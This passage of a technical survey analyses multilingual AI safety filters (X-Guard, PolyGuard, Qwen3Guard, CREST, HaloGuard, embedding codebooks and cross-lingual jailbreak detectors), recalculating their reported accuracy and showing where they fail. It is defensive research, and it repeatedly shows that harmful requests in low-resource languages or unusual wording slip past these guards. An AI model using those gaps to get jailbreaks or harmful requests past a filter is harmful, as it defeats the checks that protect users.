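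A refusal is also hard for the system to handle. If the system sends the refusal message to the classifier, the classifier will probably score it as harmless, because it is a polite English sentence. If the system blocks every text that the translator refuses, the translator becomes a second filter, with no threshold for the operator to adjust. It might, for instance, refuse to translate a complaint that quotes an insult, and the complaint would be blocked.

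*Translate, then Detect* describes an attempt to remove the refusals by giving Llama 3.1 8B further training on TowerBlocks, a collection of translation examples. An output counted as a refusal if another model, Minos, gave it a probability above 0.95 of being one. By this measure, the retrained model refused less often in every language.

People then checked a sample of the original model's apparent refusals in five languages. All were real refusals in Thai and German, but only 75% were in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Levantine Arabic, so the original model's measured refusal rates are too high in some languages. The retrained model translated every text in the sample, but the sample was small, with as few as ten texts from some datasets.

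Retraining the translator reduced refusals but did not always improve detection. The AUC rose in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of data, and detection sometimes got worse in low-resource languages. A model can stop refusing and still translate badly, so an operator who retrains a translator should measure both refusals and detection in each language.

### X-Guard

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) describe a guard system with its own translator. They suspected that existing translators had been trained on little harmful text and so might translate it poorly. To get such text, they had a language model without refusal training answer harmful prompts. They then translated about 39,000 responses into 132 languages with Google's translation service, producing about 5 million pairs of texts.

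They used these pairs to retrain mBART-50, an open translation model that covers about 50 languages. X-Guard first detects the language of a text. It sends English text straight to a guard model with 3 billion parameters and translates everything else first. The guard model writes a short assessment, then a verdict and the category of harm. An operator can read the assessment to see why X-Guard flagged a text, but an assessment based on a bad translation would be wrong even if it was convincing.

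Retraining improved the translator a lot. Upadhayay and Behzadan measured this with BLEU, which scores the overlap between a translation and a reference text from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 23 to 40 in the languages that mBART-50 already covered, such as Kazakh and Mongolian. In the new languages, it rose from 4 to 19, which is still poor. mBART-50 did not already cover Amharic, Hausa, Tibetan or Uyghur.

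The test of the whole X-Guard system used 500 English responses and their machine translations into the other languages. X-Guard labelled 97% of the English texts correctly but only 70% of the translated ones. It missed 4% of the harmful texts in English and 35% in the other languages. It also flagged 1% of the harmless texts in English and 23% in the other languages.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the translations cost. Suppose a share *t* of the texts reach the guard model with their meaning intact, and the guard model treats them as it treats English. The rest are so garbled that it flags a share *g* of them, whether or not the original was harmful. Then

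harmful texts flagged: 0.96t + g(1 − t) = 0.65

harmless texts flagged: 0.01t + g(1 − t) = 0.23.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.95*t* = 0.42, so *t* is about 0.44 and *g* about 0.40. X-Guard performs as if 44% of the texts were translated correctly and it guessed on the rest. Real translations are often partly right, so 44% is not an estimate of how many were good. The result does show that X-Guard both misses harmful texts and flags harmless ones, so a different threshold would not fix its errors.

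The guard model can clearly do better than this. In French, which other software translates very well, X-Guard scored 70%. Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, which reads the original text, scored 87%. Upadhayay and Behzadan compared the two in seven languages other than English. X-Guard did better in four, and the averages were almost equal (78% for X-Guard and 79% for Llama Guard). So translation gave no clear advantage in these languages, although X-Guard is less than half the size. They did not compare the two in low-resource languages, which Llama Guard 3 does not officially support.

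X-Guard did better on code-switching. On 100 mixed-language prompts, half of them harmful, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. However, Upadhayay and Behzadan designed it to recognise this kind of mixture and translate it piece by piece, so the test is weaker evidence of how well it handles the ordinary code-switching of bilingual speakers, who may change language in the middle of a sentence.

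The 70% figure may overstate or understate how well X-Guard would perform in real use. Its translator learned from Google's translations and was tested on more of them, so its task was easier than translating text by native speakers. But some of Google's translations may have lost the harmful meaning, in which case a correct verdict of "safe" would count as a miss. The original labels also came from a panel of language models, which often disagreed. Upadhayay and Behzadan call the system a proof of concept and say it needs more training before production use.

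X-Guard's developers traced low scores in several languages to the translator and suggest that adding so many languages to one small model made it worse at each. They propose a set of specialised translators, with the language detector choosing between them. This could work well for languages that already have plenty of translated text. But most translation studies for Tigrinya have had fewer than 20,000 sentence pairs to train on, according to *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025). X-Guard's developers generated about twice that number by machine for each of their languages.

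## Training one filter for many languages

A service that translates messages before filtering them needs a good translator for every language and has to run it on every message. A developer can instead translate labelled English examples once and train a single guard model on them. The guard then classifies users' messages in their original language. A mistranslation affects one training example among thousands rather than the decision on a real message, although errors that recur throughout a language can still train the guard to misclassify messages.

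The developer can also train the filter on only a few languages and rely on cross-lingual transfer for the others. PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard, CREST and HaloGuard combine the two methods in different proportions. The main results for each guard come from its own developers, and three of the four were developed by companies: Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), Repello AI (CREST) and Astroware AI (HaloGuard).

### Translated examples and real conversations

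In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) translated WildGuardMix, an English collection of requests to chatbots and the chatbots' responses, into 16 other languages with open translation models. This gave them 1.47 million examples, or roughly 90,000 per language. They added 430,000 examples from real conversations between people and chatbots, and trained three guards with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on all 1.91 million.

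Labelling that many texts by hand would be very expensive, so language models did most of it. GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 assigned harm categories to the English originals, and a third model helped settle disagreements. Each translation received the same label as its original. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations, because Llama Guard 3 did poorly on languages other than English.

An inherited label is right only if the translation is still as harmful as the original. To check this, Kumar and colleagues had three people who knew both languages rate each of 50 texts in each of the 16 languages. The raters gave the translations an average of 81 points out of 100, and the majority label for a translation nearly always matched the one for its original. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same people saw both versions. The raters also disagreed a lot about which texts were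 harmful, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.48 in every language on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Responses were harder to translate than prompts. In a trial on 1,725 examples per language, GPT-4o rated 89% of the Portuguese translations of prompts entirely correct, but only 28% of the translations of responses. Most of the other responses had a few errors, and 6% were bad. This is probably because longer texts give a translator more chances to make errors. An output filter trained on translated data therefore probably learns from worse translations than an input filter does.

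On its developers' own test set, PolyGuard's F1 (multiplied by 100) was 87 for prompts and 74 for responses, compared with 68 and 66 for Llama Guard 3. But the test set is also a translation of WildGuardMix, so it resembles PolyGuard's training data. Other tests were harder. On XSafety, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard's F1 fell from 72 in English to 35 in other languages. The scores of every other guard in the comparison fell too, so bad translations or labels may explain some of the drop.

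The most useful experiment compares the two sources of training data. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Training data | Developers' translated test (F1) | Four other multilingual tests (F1) | Eight sets of harmful text (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only (1.47 million) | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8% |
| Real conversations only (0.43 million) | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3% |
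| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3% |

Training on the translations made a big difference on the translated test but almost none on the other tests. Training on the real conversations worked just as well on those other tests, with less than a third as many examples. The 8-billion-parameter version did better on them with real conversations alone than with both kinds of data, while the smallest version did worse.

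Kumar and colleagues recommend combining the two, and point out that the outside tests resemble the real conversations. The last column also measures only recall, which a guard can raise by flagging more text, harmful or not. Even so, one real conversation appears to be as useful for training as several translated ones. This is a disadvantage for low-resource languages, where a developer may be able to get translations but will find few real conversations with chatbots.

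Better translations might not help much either. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to flag bad translations, then removed the flagged ones from the training data. One guard then got worse on most tests, while another improved.

Training data in a language also doesn't guarantee good results in it. The 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard caught 46% of a set of toxic Thai tweets and 65% of a set of toxic Ukrainian texts, although its training data included Thai but not Ukrainian. The two sets differ, so these results don't show that PolyGuard works better in Ukrainian than in Thai. But they do suggest that its training in other languages, perhaps Russian and Polish, helps it detect toxic Ukrainian text.

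Kumar and colleagues say their method doesn't work yet for low-resource languages, because the models it needs are not good enough in those languages.

### The data behind Qwen3Guard's 119 languages

Qwen3Guard depends far more on transfer between languages. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, about 30,000 of the 1.19 million training examples are in Thai, which has the smallest share of any listed language. All the unlisted languages together have about 67,000.

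Divided evenly among 106 languages, the 67,000 examples would come to about 630 each, but the real division is probably much less even. The Qwen Team translated its data into 15 additional languages. If the originals were in Chinese and English, 11 of those 15 are the other languages with a listed share, and the remaining four account for most of the 67,000. About 100 of the 119 languages would then have little or no safety data.

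The shortage is worse for responses. They make up 59% of the whole training set but only 28% (about 19,000) of the examples in the unlisted languages.

Most of the labels came from votes among several Qwen models, which agreed well with human labels on a small validation set (F1 above 0.9). To assign the "controversial" label, the team split the data into two halves and trained a strict and a lenient guard on one half by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Both guards then labelled the other half, and text on which they disagreed became "controversial". The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

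Two guards can label a text differently because it is borderline, or because they are weak in its language. The second reason might explain why Qwen3Guard labels so much toxic Arabic text "controversial", and the same could happen in any language in which the underlying model is weak. The report doesn't test this.

The Qwen Team tested its filter on prompts in 40 languages and responses in 17, so at least 79 of the 119 languages have no published result for prompts, and at least 102 have none for responses. The 17 are PolyGuard's languages, which all have plenty of text available. The test responses in them are translations from English.

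On the prompts, in strict mode, the size of the guard mattered much more outside English:

| Qwen3Guard | English (F1) | Average of 30 less prominent languages (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| 4 billion | 91.6 | 79.8 |
| 8 billion | 92.1 | 83.9 |

The smallest model is far cheaper to run and scores only two points lower in English, but it scores 12 points lower in the other languages. A developer who looked only at the English column would choose it without seeing the larger drop. The Qwen Team attributes the results in these languages to Qwen3, the underlying language model. The table is consistent with that explanation, since a larger model usually knows more languages well.

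### Grouping languages by similarity

If a filter has to rely mostly on transfer from the languages it was trained on, its developer should choose those languages with care. To help with this choice, *CREST* translated the MultiJail prompts into 100 languages and ran every translation through XLM-R, which turns each token into a list of numbers. It averaged these lists to get an embedding for each sentence, then averaged the sentence embeddings to get one for each language. Since the prompts are the same in every language, differences between the language embeddings should come from the languages themselves, such as their scripts and grammar, or from the quality of the translations.

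A standard method called k-means then sorts the languages into groups. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The averages are (1, 1) for Spanish, (1, 2) for Galician, (6, 5) for Hindi and (7, 5) for Marathi, and the developer wants two groups.

1. Choose two starting centres, for example the positions of Spanish and Galician.
2. Put each language in the group with the nearer centre. The squared distance from Hindi to Spanish is 5² + 4² = 41, and from Hindi to Galician it is 5² + 3² = 34. Hindi therefore joins Galician's group, and so does Marathi.
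3. Move each centre to the average of its group. The first stays at (1, 1), and the second moves to about (4.7, 4).
4. Assign the languages again. Galician is now nearer to (1, 1), so it switches to Spanish's group. The centres move to (1, 1.5) and (6.5, 5), and further rounds change nothing.

The developer now picks one data-rich language from each group, here Spanish and Hindi, and trains the filter on those. This should also help the filter with Galician and Marathi, because XLM-R represents Galician similarly to Spanish and Marathi similarly to Hindi.

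CREST's developers used the real embeddings to sort languages into eight groups, then chose one or two languages from each. The 13 chosen were English, Spanish, German, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. The developers translated 30,000 labelled English examples from the Aegis 2.0 dataset into the other 12 languages.

The reason for choosing eight groups is unclear. *CREST* states that eight gave "maximal inertia". Inertia is the total squared distance between the languages and the centres of their groups. The lowest achievable value shrinks as the number of groups grows, so it would be highest with one group, not eight. The developers may have used some other rule and described it wrongly.

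To see whether the groups matter, they trained filters on Hindi, on Chinese and on both, then tested each filter on six languages from Hindi's group and six from Chinese's group.

| Training language | Six languages in Hindi's group (F1) | Six languages in Chinese's group (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Both | 87.6 | 87.4 |

Training on a language from the matching group added 3.6 points for Hindi's group but only 0.8 for Chinese's. Also training on a language from a different group added another 1.4 and 1.5 points, respectively, possibly because the filter had more examples to learn from. Variety may therefore matter about as much as similarity. *CREST* doesn't compare its 13 languages with 13 picked at random or with the 13 that have the most data, so it's hard to say how much the grouping contributes.

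The result also suggests that developers who only want better transfer have little reason to restrict a guard to one region, as SEALGuard does for Southeast Asian languages. A regional guard could still be worthwhile if its developers collect local slang and topics that translated English data lacks.

Another experiment compared filters trained on the target language with filters trained on a related one. In Assamese, a filter trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the filter trained on Hindi did slightly better than one trained on Sindhi (86.1 compared with 85.6). This suggests that machine-translated examples in a low-resource language add little if a related language already has good examples. The experiment can't show how much examples written by Assamese or Sindhi speakers would add, because all the training data was translated.

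### CREST in languages it was not trained on

CREST's developers tested two versions of the filter on six English benchmarks and on machine translations of them into 11 unseen languages, including Hausa, Javanese, Pashto and Sinhala. The larger version has about 500 million parameters, and the smaller one has half as many.

| | English (average F1) | 11 unseen languages (average F1) |
|---|---|---|
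| Smaller CREST | 83.7 | 77.7–85.7 |
| Larger CREST | 86.3 | 82.6–86.3 |

The larger version appears to perform almost as well in languages for which it had no safety data as in those for which it did. But three of the six benchmarks (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam2K) contain only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them.

F1 on these three depends only on recall *R*: F1 = 2*R*/(1 + *R*). On HarmBench, the larger CREST model's F1 of 86.9 in English means it caught 77% of the harmful requests. In the unseen languages it caught between 73% and 82%. These are respectable figures for such a small filter, but they don't measure how often it blocks harmless messages.

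Another benchmark, from JailbreakBench, has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. A filter that flagged all 200 would have an F1 of 66.7. The larger CREST model scored 78.1 in English and between 68.6 and 77.9 in the unseen languages. The smaller one scored 70.4 in English and below 66.7 in two of the 11 languages. Given this baseline, the averages in the table look much less impressive, although the scores don't mean that the smaller model flags everything.

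The smaller CREST seems to flag too much in at least one language, Javanese. On HarmBench it scored higher in Javanese than in English (91.5 against 80.9), so it caught more harmful requests. On Aegis 2.0, which also contains harmless texts, it scored lower in Javanese (80.2 against 84.2). The simplest explanation is that it flags more texts in Javanese, both harmful and harmless, though the translations may also have changed some of the texts.

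The developers acknowledge that machine translation limits what their tests can show, and they also tried two datasets with local safety labels. On IndicSafe, which covers languages of India, the larger CREST had an F1 of 81.8 on the original texts and 84.9 on English translations. PolyGuard, with 2.5 billion parameters by *CREST*'s count, scored 91.4 on the same translations. For these languages, an operator might get better results by translating messages and using a larger English-capable guard, as long as the translations are about as good as IndicSafe's. Translation would add a delay, though, and one of CREST's main advantages is speed, which its developers say is more than ten times that of large guards.

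On the second dataset, Cultural Kaleidoscope, the smaller CREST model scored 69.4, the larger one 56.8, and PolyGuard 75.7. *CREST* attributes its weaker result here to the gap between translated and naturally collected text. The larger model's lower score is odd, because it did better than the smaller one on nearly all the translated tests. Perhaps it fitted the translated training data more closely and became worse on other text, but one dataset is not enough to tell.

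### When a filter treats a script as a danger sign

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes how translated training data can make a filter flag harmless text. An early version of the filter learned from both harmful and harmless examples in English, but only from harmful examples in other languages. It labelled the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

A training set might contain 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts in English, and 500 prompts in Chinese, all harmful. A filter can then label every Chinese prompt correctly by recognising the script, without understanding a word. A test using only harmful Chinese prompts wouldn't reveal this, because the filter would catch every one. If the training set also had 500 harmless Chinese prompts, the filter would have to use the content of the Chinese prompts to tell harmful from harmless.

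HaloGuard's developers created their examples in pairs. They started from a written policy that divides harmful and harmless content into 2,940 narrow subjects. For each harmful subject, a language model wrote a harmful prompt and a harmless twin with much of the same vocabulary. A prompt about committing arson, for instance, might be paired with one about how investigators recognise it. The developers then translated both prompts into 46 languages besides English, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. They kept each pair and all its translations together in either the training data or the test data, so the guard couldn't score well by recognising a prompt whose twin it had seen in training.

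Some translators returned a refusal in the target language instead of a translation. A keyword search missed one in Swahili, which ended up in the data as a harmless prompt. The developers therefore compared each output's embedding with those of 16 stock refusals. Refusals had a similarity of 0.85 to 0.95 and real translations 0.40 to 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separated them. A second check removed translations that kept repeating the same words, a fault in 27% of one translator's Yoruba output.

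A third check used another language model to reject translations that had softened a harmful prompt. In a trial in Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review had found accurate. The developers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, although it was most needed in these languages. Nothing else in the pipeline catches a fluent but softened translation in them, so some Amharic prompts labelled harmful may be harmless and would teach the guard to block ordinary messages.

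*HaloGuard 1.0* also puts the ratio between the two kinds of example at about 1:1 in each language, but its breakdown of the final data shows a less even balance.

| Languages | Harmful share of the examples |
|---|---|
| English | 45% |
| Seven African languages | 36% |
| Six Southeast Asian languages | 30% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25% |

One reason is that translators refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in a typical language, and more in low-resource ones. The developers also added a lot of ordinary harmless text.

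With these shares, the guard could learn the opposite bias. The odds that an example is harmful are about 0.83 to 1 in English, 2.4 times the odds of 0.34 to 1 in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. If the guard learned this difference fully and applied it to every text, a message that would score 0.50 in English would score only 0.29 in Korean. At a threshold of 0.5, it would miss more harm in Korean and raise fewer false alarms. The guard may not learn the difference that fully, because the content of a message is usually much better evidence. An operator could check by comparing the scores of matching messages in English and Korean.

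The smaller HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven English benchmarks. It missed 9.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* compares this with 86.2 for the largest Qwen3Guard, but uses only that guard's strict mode. The Qwen Team reports 90.0 on the same benchmarks, but it chose the better mode for each one, which favours Qwen3Guard. HaloGuard's developers also modelled their training prompts partly on the training sets of four of the seven benchmarks, so its lead would probably be smaller on unfamiliar data.

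All seven tests are in English, so they can't show whether the balanced data removed the script bias. To find out, the developers would need to measure how often the guard flags harmless messages written by native speakers of each language. This release also judges only users' requests. The developers plan to cover responses later, but for now an operator would need another guard to filter the model's responses.

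### Guards that reason before they answer

CREST gives a verdict without reasoning first, which its developers list as a limitation. Some newer guards write out their reasoning before the verdict. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, this made one of them, GuardReasoner, more accurate.

In principle, reasoning could help a guard model in a language with little safety data. A model that can interpret Bengali and has already learned the policy could work out whether a Bengali message breaks that policy, without having seen many labelled Bengali examples. It would still have to interpret the message correctly, and generating the reasoning takes time.

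MrGuard applies this approach to several languages. *CREST* criticises it for depending on inaccurate translations or synthetic data that miss the subtleties of low-resource languages. Much the same objection applies to CREST, because all of its non-English training data is machine-translated.

### Languages listed and languages checked

The number of languages on a guard's label says little about how much safety data it had in each.

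| Guard | Languages listed | Languages with safety examples | Examples per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 17 | 17 | About 90,000 translated, plus real conversations |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | Probably about 17 | 317,000 in Chinese, 30,000 in Thai, 67,000 shared by all unlisted languages |
| CREST | 100 | 13 | 30,000 |
| HaloGuard | 47 | 47 | 470,000 in English, about 17,000 in each of the others |

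Developers may also claim support for many more languages than they tested. DuoGuard, another small guard, supports 29 languages, but Kumar and colleagues note that its developers evaluated it in only four, all with abundant data. Kumar and colleagues tested it on RTP-LX and found an F1 of 92 in English and 50 in the other languages.

Human checks are even rarer. Kumar and colleagues had speakers check 50 texts per language. The Qwen Team reviewed random samples of its translations by hand but doesn't say how many, or whether the reviewers were native speakers. CREST's developers compared some of their translations with Google's machine translations. Fifty texts are enough to show that a translator is very bad in a language, but far too few to measure a guard's error rates in that language. When Sabadin and colleagues tested PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard on cases from native speakers, both did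 much worse in Arabic and Hindi than in English, even though PolyGuard had tens of thousands of training examples in each.

Multilingual filters are trained on only some minority languages. HaloGuard's training data includes Hausa and Amharic but not Tibetan or Uyghur, and PolyGuard's includes none of the four. CREST was tested on Hausa without being trained on any Hausa safety data. It might also transfer to Uyghur, but probably not to Tibetan, which XLM-R can barely process.

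## Detecting harmful intent from representations shared across languages

CREST can detect some harm in languages for which it has no safety data because its underlying model represents sentences with similar meanings similarly, even in different languages. Some researchers use this similarity more directly. Their filters can recognise a harmful request in Arabic by how close its embedding is to that of a known harmful request in English. Nobody has to retrain the chatbot or collect Arabic examples, but the method fails if the embedding model places the Arabic request far from its English equivalent.

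### When translations lie close together

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of *a* (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

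A model can cover a language without aligning it well with English, because it has to be trained to place translations close together. *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings* (2026) scored models on this alignment. LaBSE, which was trained on pairs of translated sentences, scored 0.81, and OpenAI's large embedding model scored 0.64. XLM-R covers about 100 languages but scored only 0.45. It was trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text, which does little to teach it to place a sentence near its translation.

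### Comparing requests with a codebook

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, describe a filter that needs no training of its own. It works as follows:

1. Collect known harmful requests in English. The researchers took 15,237 from a public dataset, removed duplicates and broken entries, and kept those that at least one of two guard models confirmed as unsafe. This left 13,811.
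2. Compute an embedding for each with BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model, and store the results as the "codebook".
3. Compute the embedding of each new request in its original language.
4. Calculate its cosine similarity to every entry in the codebook and keep the highest value.
5. Block the request if this value reaches the threshold.

In symbols, the score of a request *x* is

s(x) = max cos(f(x), c) over all entries c in the codebook,

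where f(x) is the embedding of *x*.

This invented example uses embeddings of two numbers, though those from BGE-M3 have 1,024. The codebook has two entries, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the threshold is 0.74. The Arabic translation of the first entry has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). All these embeddings have length 1, so the translation's similarity to the first entry is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and its similarity to the second is −0.28. The higher one is above 0.74, so the filter blocks the request. A harmless question with the embedding (1, 0) passes because its highest similarity is 0.6.

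Suppose the same harmful request is written in a language that the embedding model handles badly, and its embedding is (0.96, −0.28). Its highest similarity is 0.35, so it passes too. A threshold low enough to catch it would also block the harmless question.

Alanova and colleagues tested the filter on four English datasets and on their machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table shows the share of harmful requests it caught when it could flag at most 1% of the harmless ones.

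| Test data | English | Russian, Chinese and Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Another set of prompt injections (attempts to override a chatbot's instructions) | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The kind of request affected detection much more than the language did. The filter worked well on prompt injections that follow standard patterns, because they resemble entries in the codebook. In every language, including English, it missed at least 93% of the harmful requests in Aegis 2.0, which cover many kinds of harm in varied wording.

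The result in the first row is surprisingly low for data from the same source as the codebook, probably because the harmless requests in this dataset also resemble the codebook. Keeping false alarms near 1% in English required a threshold of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the second dataset.

Translation also lowers the scores. On the first dataset, the threshold that gave about 1% false alarms was between 0.73 and 0.75 in the other languages, so an operator who used the English value everywhere would miss more harmful requests in those languages. Alanova and colleagues propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages. But at what appears to be this setting, the filter flagged 80% of the harmless English requests in the first dataset and 29% to 55% of the translated ones.

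This also affects the study's most impressive figure, a 96% average reduction in successful attacks on three chatbots, which comes from the first dataset. In one Russian test, the filter seems to have blocked all but about eight of 500 harmful requests, or about 98%. When it could flag at most 1% of harmless requests, it caught only 22% of the harmful ones. The 96% reduction would therefore probably come with a very large number of false alarms. On Aegis 2.0, the average reduction was 19%.

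A larger codebook doesn't solve the problem. A text's score is its highest similarity to any entry, so adding an entry can raise the score but never lower it. In the first dataset, using the whole codebook instead of a quarter of it raised the share of harmful English requests caught from 95% to 98%, but it also raised false alarms from 63% to 80%.

The choice of embedding model can matter more. On the first dataset, multilingual-e5-large caught almost as many harmful English requests as BGE-M3 (24.4% compared with 25.6%). But on one set of Chinese translations it caught only 4.8%, while BGE-M3 caught 21.6%.

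### Training a detector to ignore the language

A codebook uses the embeddings a model already produces. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to represent jailbreaks similarly in every language. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The researchers started with 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and had a language model translate them into ten languages, including Bengali, Urdu, Burmese and Swahili. They then translated the results back into English and removed those whose meaning or effect had changed, which left 3,471 prompts in 11 languages.

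Their detector learns to classify each prompt, but it also has a second objective that changes the embeddings. For a prompt *i* and another prompt *p* of the same class (jailbreak or harmless), the loss to be minimised is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(i, p)/0.1) / Σ exp(cos(i, j)/0.1) ],

where the sum runs over every other prompt *j* in the training batch. The loss is small when *i* is much closer to *p* than to prompts of the other class. Training therefore pulls jailbreaks in all languages together, does the same for harmless prompts, and pushes the two groups apart.

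Suppose a batch contains a Swahili jailbreak, an English jailbreak and a harmless Swahili prompt. Before training, the Swahili jailbreak has a similarity of 0.6 to the English one and 0.7 to the harmless Swahili prompt, perhaps because they share a language. The fraction in brackets is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss drops to 0.02.

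The researchers also tried pulling together only the different versions of the same prompt. The resulting detector caught every jailbreak but flagged noticeably more harmless prompts. Putting a sentence near its translation is therefore not enough if harmful and harmless sentences are also close to each other.

In the best of five training runs, the detector had an F1 of 98.5 on 660 test prompts, 60 in each language. The five runs averaged 97.3. The 98.5 also matches the peak that the researchers found by checking the test results after each round of training, so performance on new data may be lower. GPT-5 scored 95.5 when asked whether each prompt was safe.

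To test the detector on unfamiliar languages, Jiang and colleagues left out one language at a time during training. In nine of the ten languages, it caught 28 to 30 of the 30 jailbreaks and flagged no harmless prompts. In Burmese, it caught 25 and flagged two. With so few prompts, its true recall in Burmese could be from about 66% to 93%. Even when they left out six languages at once, F1 stayed above 95%.

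This transfer depended on having several other languages in the training data. When the researchers trained the detector only on English, it caught 35 of the 330 jailbreaks in the test. Thirty of the 330 were in English, so if it caught all of those, it caught five of the other 300.

The good results in unseen languages are hard to explain by meaning alone. The main version of the detector uses DeBERTa-v3, an encoder originally trained on English, so it probably captures little of the meaning of Telugu or Burmese text. It may have learned to recognise other features that survive translation, such as the length or layout of a typical jailbreak, or names that a translator leaves unchanged. These features would help it detect familiar jailbreaks but not a short, plainly worded harmful request. Testing the detector on harmless prompts with the same length and layout as the jailbreaks could show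 whether it relies on those features.

### Using the chatbot's own representations

A chatbot already computes a representation of every request it reads, and a filter can use this instead of a separate embedding model. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) looked for the layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in which translations were most alike. Each layer's score was the average cosine similarity between sentences and their translations, minus the average for unrelated sentences. For example, if translations average 0.8 and unrelated sentences 0.5, the layer scores 0.3.

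The researchers trained a small classifier on the output of the best layer, number 57 of 81, using 2,800 English examples and their translations. On four sets of toxic and harmless text, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 59% to 68% for classifiers on three other layers. This supports the idea that closer alignment between languages helps detection. The classifier is also very fast because the chatbot has already done most of the computation, but the operator needs access to the chatbot's internal numbers.

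The full test covered 53 natural languages and 20 artificial codes, only half of which were in the training data. On those left out, OmniGuard averaged 82%, compared with 75% for a version of PolyGuard the researchers had retrained on the same languages. However, five of the seven test sets appear to contain only harmful prompts. On the other two, PolyGuard scored slightly higher than OmniGuard (74% to 73% on one and 72% to 71% on the other).

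The artificial codes are the closest this study comes to testing languages the model barely knows. The model's internal representations of their translations were much less alike, and average accuracy was 73%, compared with 86% for natural languages. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that OmniGuard may miss harm if the underlying model doesn't understand the language. In some languages, OmniGuard detected harm fairly well even though the model could hardly tell positive sentences from negative ones. This could mean that harm is easier to recognise than sentiment, but a classifier that flags too many prompts would also score well on test sets made up mostly of harmful ones.

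### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Shared representations can seem to detect harmful intent better than they do if the harmless test prompts are too easy to tell from the harmful ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a simple classifier on the hidden states that Qwen2.5 produced for English prompts, then applied it to nine other languages. They tested it once on harmful prompts and ordinary instructions, and once on XSTest, in which the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. The table shows the average AUC.

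| Languages | Ordinary harmless prompts | Similar-looking harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spanish, French, Mandarin | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Swahili, Telugu, Amharic | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The classifier seems to distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones almost perfectly in every language. When the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, as in XSTest, it loses much of its accuracy in the three low-resource languages and is close to chance in one of them. Results with another model, Aya Expanse, were much the same. The harmful and ordinary harmless prompts also differ in length, and a classifier that used only length had an AUC of 0.69 on them, compared with 0.53 on XSTest.

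Poor translation explains at most part of this drop. By Balani and Panda's measure, the Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese. Telugu also needs many more tokens per word. When the researchers controlled for both token counts and translation quality, the link between the drop and the amount of data in a language was no longer statistically clear, though nine languages are too few to separate such causes well. The two tests also use different harmful prompts, so the harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop. The paper describes XSTest's harmful prompts as safe, probably by mistake, since the number it gives matches the number of unsafe prompts in the dataset.

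These results challenge the claim in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that models represent harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. Balani and Panda argue that an earlier study, apparently that paper, used harmless prompts that were too easy. Oppong and colleagues' measurements also suggest that much of the signal found in English is missing in four African languages.

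If the representation is sound, an operator can correct a filter with a few labelled examples, perhaps even from another language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* found that a classifier for Google's Gemma, adjusted with examples in one low-resource language, had an average F1 of 0.91 both in that language and in others. For Llama, the average was 0.80 in the language used for the adjustment and 0.63 in others. If the representation is weak, such adjustments can't do much to distinguish harmless requests from the harmful ones they resemble.

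### Languages the embedding model barely knows

Tests often avoid this problem by using well-documented languages. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) tested a detector trained in English on Spanish, French and Italian. Alanova and colleagues also used only languages with plenty of data. Their study does not include Tibetan or Uyghur, and neither do those by Jiang and colleagues and by Balani and Panda.

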